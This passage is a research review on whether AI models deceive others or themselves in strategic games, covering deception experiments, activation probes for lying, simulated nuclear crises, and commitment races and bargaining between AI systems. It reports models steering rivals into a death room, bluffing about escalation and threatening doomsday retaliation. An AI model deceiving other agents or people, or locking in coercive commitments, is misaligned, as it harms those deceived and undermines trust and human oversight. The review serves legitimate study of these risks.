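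Ataraxos, a stronger Stratego program, does have explicit beliefs. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a separate network that learns to model hidden information by training on games the finished player has played against itself. Because this network is trained to predict rather than to win, its training would not reward a false belief for helping the player win. It could still make ordinary errors, such as misjudging a human who arranges pieces in an unusual way.

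Cicero, Meta's 2022 system, played Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiated alliances, at the level of strong human players. A planner predicted what everyone would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a separate language model wrote messages based on those plans. Cicero's developers trained it to be honest, but *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) notes that later research found it acting deceptively anyway. The design allows this without any false belief, because Cicero could send a promise that matched its current plan and the planner could then choose a different move.

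These systems show that a program can deceive very well without deceiving itself. They are weaker evidence about whether training would favour false beliefs, because several of them have accurate probabilities built in. Stratego and one-on-one Generals.io are also games of pure conflict, where there is no theoretical reason to expect a false belief to help against a good opponent. Diplomacy would be a better test, since its players can gain by cooperating and a reputation for stubbornness might help them, but Cicero's design already separated what it planned from what it said.

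### Language models that have the facts

A language model has no built-in table of probabilities and has to work out its position from the text it is given, so it could develop errors that nobody designed. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by telling the model the truth and observing what it tells others.

Casey and colleagues put four models in a Minecraft world with three food rooms and one "death room". An agent scored 2 points if it was alone in a food room, 1 if it shared the room with one other agent, and 0 if it shared with two or more. An agent that entered the death room lost a point. One agent learned from the game which room that was, and the others did not know that anyone had this information. The agents talked for 35 seconds and then had 35 seconds to choose rooms.

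Eight leading models each played the informed agent 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73% of runs overall, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent, which was Grok's usual approach. But Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Fable 5 did so in 82%.

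These models almost certainly weren't mistaken about the room, because the game had just named it. A false belief would also have put the agent at risk, since an agent that thought the room was safe might have gone in. The models did respond to what others knew. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the answer, without revealing which, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model.

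Casey and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, by shifting its activations in a direction associated with honesty. Deceptive behaviour fell to 0%, although the model had received no new facts. This fits the view that the model already had access to the truth.

Lies are equally easy to identify in the card game Bluff, where players lay cards face down and claim a rank for them, which the opponent can challenge. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses the game because a lie in it is a concrete false claim about cards the model can see.

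Lies about plans are harder to classify. In a simulated game about sustainability, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents announced for the next turn with what they then did. Agents misled each other even without permission to deceive. With permission, the deception rate rose to 65%, mostly because the rate of naming one target and attacking another doubled from 17% to 34%. Agents broke promises of peace hardly more often. An agent that announced an attack and then held back counted as a bluffer, but it might only have changed its mind. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent intended when it spoke.

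### Probes in a game of impostors

In the game Among Us, two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates, who try to identify the impostors and vote them out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play the game and tested whether linear probes could detect deception in the activations of one model, Microsoft's Phi-4. They trained the main probe outside the game, on examples of a model that had been asked to be honest or dishonest. On players' statements in meetings, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. On all actions, most of which involved no speech, its AUROC was 0.65 when its input was only the action.

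If the impostors had come to believe their own alibis, a probe for dishonesty should have missed them. The probe's high score on statements therefore suggests that they were bluffing. But the labels for deception closely matched the labels for impostors, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probe might be detecting the role. An impostor's instructions state its role, so the probe could score well by detecting that role, even in an impostor that was telling the truth.

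To separate lying from role, researchers need honest statements from impostors and lies from crewmates. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected both kinds from games between newer models and had another model judge each statement against what the speaker knew. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to generate all 1,616 crewmate lies by instructing a model to assert a particular falsehood.

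Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also rated 18 models on 2,054 games and found that models trained to reason were much better at deceiving than older ones, but no better at catching deception. In Trivers's theory, people deceive themselves because others can spot a conscious lie. If opponents rarely catch a lie, a model gains little by believing it. Training against today's models may therefore put little pressure on an agent to believe its own lies.

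Some probe results are even weaker evidence of a deceiver's own beliefs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini using software tools under pressure. The probes used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those records. Their AUROC for detecting falsified information was 0.979, yet they caught only 56.8% of cases when set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to 1%. Such probes can help an auditor, but because they measure GLM's response to a falsehood, they can't show whether Gemini believed it.

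### What a model states and what it represents

The evidence so far concerns facts that the model already has. A bargainer's useful delusions would more often be about something uncertain, such as how the other side will act. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines how three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) estimate such unknowns in games. These included a simple form of poker, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated games in which both players choose one of two actions. Sobotka and colleagues asked each model what it thought about the hidden information, and separately trained probes to predict that information from the model's activations.

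The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five comparisons. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues also used the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy to calculate the best response. Playing that response would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement.

So a model can give a poor estimate while its activations contain the information for a better one. That gap need not be strategic. The opponents in the repeated games followed fixed strategies, so no misstatement could have influenced them. The models also had no training in these games that might have rewarded misstatements.

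Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract from a model, which the model may not be using. In the repeated games, the opponent's strategy is close to the frequency of its past actions, and a similar predictor that saw only the game record did nearly as well as the probe. The 95% figure may therefore show mainly that the models failed to act on a simple count of past actions.

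Strategic delusions are also hard to detect with a probe trained to predict the truth. Such a probe can reveal what information was available to a model, but it would hide the kind of consistent bias that selection is supposed to favour. If a model's estimate of the chance that its opponent would yield were always 20 percentage points too high, the probe would learn to subtract the 20 points and output an accurate estimate.

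When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different estimate of the opponent, play in the repeated games moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss was no better than chance. If beliefs affect a model's actions this weakly, distorting them would be an unreliable way to make it stubborn, and it would be easier to train the actions directly. These are fairly small models, though, and the link may be stronger in newer ones.

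An experiment with a chess variant found very large errors with no strategic purpose. In the game, a player wins by capturing the opponent's secretly royal piece, and each player can sometimes secretly transfer royal status to another piece. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asked models on every turn for a move and for the probability that each enemy piece was the royal one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was.

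The opponent was a simple program that ignored the model's beliefs, so overconfidence could not have intimidated it. The sample of captures is also skewed, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent is protecting. Even so, on a standard measure of error, the model's stated probabilities were about seven times worse than giving every enemy piece the same probability. A model can hold such beliefs and still win, as Joshi points out, so a researcher who saw only the wins might mistake the confidence for a strength.

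### Debaters who both expect to win

Overconfidence might have more effect in a contest between two models that can answer each other. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately bet from 0 to 100 on their own chance of winning. If both judged their chances accurately, their bets should add up to about 100.

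The average bet was 72.9 before either side had seen the other's case, and it rose to 83.3 by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished by putting their chances of winning at 75% or more. Weak judging can't explain this, because two sides can't both have a 75% chance of winning the same debate, however it is judged.

Prasad and Nguyen then had models debate copies of themselves, which removes any difference in skill. They ran another 60 debates in each condition below.

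| Condition | Average opening bet | Average final bet |
|---|---|---|
| Private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Private bets, after learning that the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Bets that both debaters could see | 63.5 | 74.2 |

The comparison of private and visible bets is the most direct evidence on whether the models were bluffing. A model that inflated its confidence to impress its opponent should have bet more when the opponent could see the bet. The opening bets were almost identical, which suggests ordinary miscalibration. But Prasad and Nguyen found that where the private reasoning gave a number, 20.4% of visible bets disagreed with it, compared with 17.6% of private bets. That small difference might reflect some bluffing, but the number in the reasoning may not be the model's real estimate either.

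The models also had little to gain from seeming confident. Confidence couldn't make the opponent back down, as it might in a game of chicken, because the opponent still had to give its next speech. Their overconfidence seems more likely to have come from thinking mainly about their own side. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think through how either side could win, bets rose by only about 3 points during the debate. Listing the weaknesses of their own case had a similar effect on the students in the mock lawsuits.

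### Threats and forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is a closer match to Chicken, because opponents can give way in a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, privately forecast the opponent's next action, announced its own action, and then chose what to do. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, with 125 for nuclear threats, 450 for the use of tactical weapons and 1,000 for all-out war.

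This design records a private estimate and a public signal, both of which are needed to test for bluffing. The last column excludes games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Announcements that matched its action | Average bias in its forecasts | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 72–75% | Expected 6 points too much aggression | 8 of 12 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 72–75% | Expected 43 points too little | 6 of 12 |
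| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50% | Expected 55 points too much | 4 of 12 |

Claude is the clearest case of bluffing. It did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but once it was using stronger measures, it went further than announced in 60–70% of cases. Its forecasts were almost unbiased on average, so its misleading announcements did not come with a generally distorted view of its opponents.

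It's less certain that the announcements fooled anyone. Payne's account of the rules is not fully consistent, but Payne says that neither side saw the other's current announcement before choosing an action. If so, a false announcement could not affect the opponent's action on that turn. It could only affect the model's reputation, and the opponent would see the announcement together with the action that contradicted it.

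The most dramatic episode is less deceptive than it looks. After spending 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, GPT-5.2 announced a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, scored at 725, and chose exactly that. A rule that simulated accidents then raised the action to 1,000, an all-out nuclear strike.

GPT-5.2's forecasts come closest to the wishful thinking that Heller and Winter expected selection to favour. It repeatedly predicted that opponents would be more restrained than they were. Wishful thinking helps in Chicken because a driver who expects the other to swerve will drive straight on. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to hold back, but it held back too, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. Payne suspects that training to avoid harmful outputs caused this restraint, though he can't prove it from outside the company. With a deadline,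 GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won six of eight games.

Other errors lost games. Claude was well ahead with one turn left in a 12-turn game, and it took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike, which won it the game under the rules.

Gemini often described its unpredictability as a tool, much as Nixon described his own supposed madness. In one game, it wrote that it could separate its public fervour from its private calculations, which would make the madness feigned. But the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures, and every model had to assess itself, so Gemini may have been playing the part it had been given. The reputation did not seem to help much, since Gemini won the fewest games.

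No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions during the tournament. After nuclear threats or strikes, opponents reduced their aggression only 25% of the time. A model can't gain much by showing confidence, whether real or feigned, when its opponents so rarely give way. The tournament had only 21 games, and the models had no training in the simulation, so the results can't show which beliefs such training would favour.

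### An experiment that could tell the difference

None of these studies trained one model against opponents that could observe its beliefs and an identical model against opponents that couldn't. That comparison would directly test whether a belief became distorted because the distortion helped the model. Prasad and Nguyen come closest by comparing private bets with visible ones, but they changed only the instructions.

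The two-firm market would suit this experiment, because theory predicts that an error helps there. Researchers could start by splitting copies of one model into two groups and rewarding each copy for its true profit. Each copy would read reports implying that the intercept was 12, form an estimate, and choose its output. In the first group only, accurate rivals could read the copy's estimate before choosing their own output. Rivals would face a different copy each time, so they couldn't learn a particular copy's habits instead.

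Afterwards, the researchers would check how each copy behaved when no rival was watching. The rent decision described earlier would work well as a test, because a firm that really believed the intercept was 15 would pay and one with an accurate belief would refuse.

| What training produced | Estimate that rivals read in the first group | Estimate in the second group | Response to a rent of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
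| A belief distorted because it paid | About 15 | About 12 | Only the first group pays |
| A feigned belief | About 15 | About 12 | Both groups refuse |
| An ordinary error | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The same in both groups |
| Accurate beliefs | About 12 | About 12 | Both groups refuse |

If rivals relied on the estimate each copy reported, the copies could learn to lie. If rivals used a probe instead, training might produce activations that registered as confidence on the probe but had no effect on other decisions. As with the boastful firms, fakers would earn more than sincere believers. The rent decision is therefore essential for telling the two apart. It would have to stay out of training, because a copy that lost money on rent would learn to correct its estimate or its answer.

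The researchers would also need to train the probe on questions where a false answer brought no advantage. Otherwise, the probe might learn to correct the bias they were looking for. Training in the market could then change how the copies represented their estimates, so a probe that worked at the start might stop working.

Two additions to the experiment would rule out other explanations. In a third group, rivals could see an estimate taken at random from another copy. If an error also appeared there, something about the set-up would be causing it, rather than the rivals' response to the copy's own belief. The researchers could also use a game where pessimism helps, such as the one with Anna and Ben, and see whether the error changed direction. An error caused by a general tendency towards confidence would stay the same.

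Negotiations or crises would be more realistic settings, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested using Payne's simulation to test how models handle commitments. But the best error is much harder to calculate in these settings, and the models would first have to face opponents that sometimes back down.

If the first group developed false beliefs, the researchers could continue its training with rivals that could no longer read its beliefs. The false beliefs would then lower profit, so any that had lasted only because they raised it should fade.

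## Commitment races between AI systems

An AI system that has bound itself to a demand may be unable to withdraw it, whereas further training might remove a false belief that is no longer useful. If committing first brings an advantage, AI systems may commit before they know enough to choose well. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that races to commit first could end in disastrous conflict.

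### Why it pays to commit before learning

Kokotajlo considers agents that judge every action only by its expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even when the threatener was counting on that. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards and bullies. When such agents meet, Kokotajlo argues, the first to commit can largely control what the others do.

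Being first means committing before learning what the other agent has done, even if the other committed earlier, because an agent gives in only to commitments it has learned about. Suppose A commits on Monday and B on Friday. If B has heard about A's commitment, it gives in. Otherwise, it commits as freely as if it had gone first, and the two commitments may clash. B can even win if A worked out on Monday what B would do on Friday and gave way in advance.

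Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it knows little. More thought would lead to a better commitment, but it also makes the agent more likely to discover another agent's commitment that it would have to give in to. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, where each player is tempted to stop too early. If others can observe an agent's reasoning, bluffing is impossible and the pressure to commit early is constant. An agent could respond by becoming updateless, which is like making many commitments at once. Taken to its limit, this version of the problem is a race to make the least informed decision. Kokotajlo credits Demski, Wei Dai and Scott Garrabrant with describing it before him.

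Commitments made this way may be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about the problem and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Years later they meet and find that they define bullying differently. For example, suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard of fairness, is the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which here is 50 each. A rival standard, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That fraction is two-thirds here, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each has committed to punishing the other for asking too much.

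Kokotajlo did not claim that disaster was the default outcome, and he described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held. He later added that they had stood the test of time.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example, in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out. Schelling's bargainers faced the same danger when both could sign before either letter arrived.

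Suppose, for example, that the whole is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 40. Each side's expected payoff from a fight is then 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. A system that waits can take the remaining 40 if the other has locked in a demand for 60, or split the whole evenly if the other has also waited. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
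|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If A thinks B will lock in with probability q, A expects 60 − 50q from locking in and 50 − 10q from waiting. Locking in is better when q is below 1/4. If both systems have accurate beliefs and randomise, each locks in a quarter of the time, they fight about one time in 16, and each gets 47.5 on average. Both would prefer that they both wait, but either would lock in if it were sure the other would wait.

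A could instead make a demand that it drops if it verifies that B has made an incompatible one. The Center points out that this may not solve the problem, because A may expect B to exploit this by asking for a lot, and so prefer to make an unconditional demand.

### False confidence in a race

Overconfidence makes an early commitment look safe. Suppose B will lock in 40% of the time, but A puts the chance at 10%. A locks in and gets 40 on average, although waiting would have given it 46. If each system thinks the other has less than a 25% chance of locking in, both lock in every time and each gets 10. An overconfident agent also has less reason to find out what the other has done before it commits.

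A visible false belief can end a race or make it worse, depending on when the other side discovers it. If B has not yet committed when it learns that A is certain to demand 60, B does best to settle for 40. The race ends without a fight, and A gains from its error. If B has already committed, it learns this too late to back down.

B may also notice A's overconfidence while A is still free to choose, which gives B a reason to commit first. B can then lock in 60 itself and show A the proof, and A will take the 40 if it still responds to evidence.

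A therefore gains from the false belief mainly if it has also committed, or if nobody can correct the belief in time. Combining the belief with a commitment is dangerous because evidence can correct the belief without undoing the commitment. Even if A learns that B locks in 40% of the time, the successor A has built will keep demanding 60.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

People seldom carry out ruinous threats, partly because giving in once invites more threats. Even a purely selfish child won't hand over lunch money if that would encourage a bully to come back. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why reputation and retaliation might restrain AI systems less than people. An AI system could commit to devastating retaliation by changing its own code, and others might readily believe it. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may not expect to meet powerful opponents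 who would exploit a reputation for weakness. He adds that people do carry out brutal threats, especially where no government stops them, and that AI systems ought to behave better than people.

He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents were lucky that she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

The point about credibility is weaker for today's neural networks because their commitments are hard to read. Current models also don't clearly behave like Kokotajlo's agents. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models seldom backed down when threatened. Committing first gains little against such opponents, but two such models are more likely to clash with each other.

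A capable agent might also refuse unfair demands often enough that others gain nothing by making them, as a participant in the 2024 discussion of updatelessness suggested for Chicken. Suppose B considers an even split fair, and A has locked in a demand for 60. If B gives in with probability r and otherwise fights, A gets 60r + 10(1 − r), which is less than the 50 it would get from an even split when r is below 0.8. B could give in slightly less than 80% of the time. This lowers B's payoff to about 34, from the 40 it would get by always giving in, but if A foresees this, it has nothing to gain from the demand. If A makes the demand anyway, they fight only about one time in five.

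This policy deters A only if A considers B's likely response before committing. Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AI systems may fail to do this, because the race pushes them to commit early, possibly before they have become clever in the relevant ways.

### The argument that nobody needs to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents would have enough time. An agent can put off reading or simulating the other side's commitment for as long as it likes, much as the Copenhagen players chose not to look at a demand. It has to commit before it looks, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that the other side can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is pressing, so both sides can think carefully and choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

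The post also suggests a rule to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, and both sides end up with 47%. Without the extra half-point penalty, an agent could demand 70% without risk, because at worst the other side would cut it back to the 49% it could have had anyway. By the same arithmetic, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands for two-thirds would leave nothing, so the rule gives little protection against a large clash.

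A day after posting, the author was less sure and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. An agent that is just thinking about what to demand might imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence it.

Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose B plans to stand firm against everybody, except opponents that locked themselves in before they could know about this exception. The exception saves B from a fight with such opponents, and it can't encourage anyone to become one, because it doesn't cover opponents that knew about it. B therefore seems to have every reason to add it. But if agents like B do so, an agent that locks itself in blindly gets what it demands, and committing in ignorance becomes advantageous again. The author still thought the rule about the pie might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

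A commenter defended refusal on different grounds, arguing that it punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible, even if the resulting agent can no longer change its mind. If many agents make themselves inflexible to exploit others, the others will learn to suspect every inflexible agent and refuse its demands. The author thought this might be right, but at first couldn't see how B's refusal could influence a simpler agent that can't simulate B. The author then suggested that B's decision might depend partly on simple reasoning that the other agent can foresee.

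### Changing a commitment after thinking of something new

If agents can't avoid committing early, they could at least make commitments that allow for their own ignorance. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that settles on a policy and later thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it. For example, an AI system might not have imagined some of its opponents' ideas about fairness. An updateless agent's prior gives no probability to possibilities it never conceived of.

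A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its original policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility at the start, then follows the policy that looks best from that prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes this as allowing some probabilities to change without fully updating on the evidence.

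In one example, Alice plays Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, against a driver who moves first and can predict her. She has considered only drivers who respond sensibly to her policy, so she decides to dare whatever happens and expects the other driver to swerve. He dares instead, and it occurs to Alice that some drivers may dare no matter what she does.

As in the earlier calculation, she should swerve if, at the start, she should have put the chance of meeting such a driver above 1/10. She swerves if she decides that she should have considered the two kinds of driver equally likely, but if she decides that the chance should have been 1/20, she dares even though she can see the car coming.

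However, a calculating driver can exploit her. If he foresees that daring will make her think of stubborn drivers and swerve, he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They describe another agent that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it. In this game, that agent has to keep daring even though it now considers daring a mistake. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept the exploitation.

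Open-mindedness would help an AI system that commits before considering that its opponent might be stubborn. It would help less if the system had considered this but misjudged how common stubborn opponents were. If Alice had put their share at 1% when it was really 50%, meeting one would not give her a new idea to consider, so she would crash.

Open-minded agents may also have a reason to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, agents could again face pressure to commit early, this time by becoming closed-minded.

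### Making conflict cheaper

Another approach leaves the agents' demands unchanged and reduces the damage when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

In one version, two sides agree that if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If both demanded 60%, each would have an even chance of getting everything without losing 40 by fighting, so each would expect 50 instead of 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

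Simulated war can work even if the two sides disagree about what is fair or who would win. Suppose the simulation gives them even odds, but A thinks it would win a real war 80% of the time. To A, a real war seems worth 80 − 40 = 40, which is less than the 50 that simulated war is worth. A would insist on a real war only if it overestimated its chances by more than 40 percentage points. If each side would lose only 10 by fighting, A would insist on a real war if it overestimated its chances by more than 10 points. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to make a side reject simulated war when it would lose little by fighting.

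An improvement can leave the conflict in place. The Center describes two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without using such devices.

Surrogate goals are meant to make threats less harmful. An agent builds a successor that also cares about something otherwise worthless, such as a particular file, and that gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against what the agent really values. If deleting the file is easier than doing real damage, a threatener will threaten the file. If the successor refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally cared about. The successor has to give in about as often as the agent did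 before, because threateners would return to the real target if it gave in less often to threats against the file, and would have a reason to make more threats if it gave in more often. A surrogate goal is an unusual preference that others can see, and it requires no false belief.

### When would each side agree?

An agent may reject an improvement that would benefit everyone if it fears that accepting would weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this fear in games between programs, like Tennenholtz's. Before acting, the programs compute what would happen if both followed their default strategies. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

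The players might then fight over which improvement to propose. To avoid this, each program can specify a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of just one. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose including fallbacks that give the other player no more than it would have got by surrendering completely, so that it has no reason to bargain harder to get them.

Suppose Carla and Dev have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. A morning meeting is worth 3 to Carla and 1 to Dev, an evening meeting is worth 1 to Carla and 3 to Dev, and a noon meeting is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite time, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. If the meeting instead defaults to noon when the assistants disagree, each employer gets 1, the same as if their assistant had given in.

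An outcome is efficient if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by using a certain kind of program. When both players use such programs, each is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. For Carla and Dev, that payoff is 1. The guarantee is worth nothing when a player that surrenders completely gets nothing. If two AI systems can divide 100 in any way they like, the lowest payoff is zero, which is less than the 10 that each gets from fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may do no better than the guarantee, so their proof doesn't ensure that both sides would accept a simulated war worth 50 to each.

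The proof also requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these fallbacks. This assumption seems reasonable if a player that bargained harder would lose the fallback. But the Center notes that an opponent may look only at whether an agent uses such improvements, and bargain harder with every agent that does. It adds that one of the programs in the paper needs changing, because it offers the fallback even to opponents that have become more aggressive. An agent that falsely believes it will be punished may also refuse an agreement that would have left it no worse off.

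DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose their programs independently and know each other's payoffs. In a race, one side may commit first, and its willingness to renegotiate could then reveal private information. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need independent choices, but has not yet checked this precisely.

Cheaper conflict may also encourage larger demands. In the example with two demands for 60%, a simulated war makes a clash worth 50 to each side, so locking in beats waiting by 10 whatever the other side does. A system that would otherwise have waited now locks in, and if its rival rejects simulated wars, the fight is real. Counterparts may therefore refuse to take part unless they can rule out inflated demands. The Center distinguishes two conditions they might impose:

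- *Participation independence* means that the agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part.
- *Foreknowledge independence* means that the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent might demand 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known there would be no simulated war. Such an agent has participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers have not settled which of the two conditions counterparts would require.

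The order of commitments may also matter. An agent that knows threats will be aimed at a worthless file has little to lose by making extreme demands, while a successor that cares about the file has a reason to be more careful. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if the agent adopts them before making any other commitments, and a hasty demand could rule them out.

Safety rules could have the same effect. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without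 considering these alternatives.
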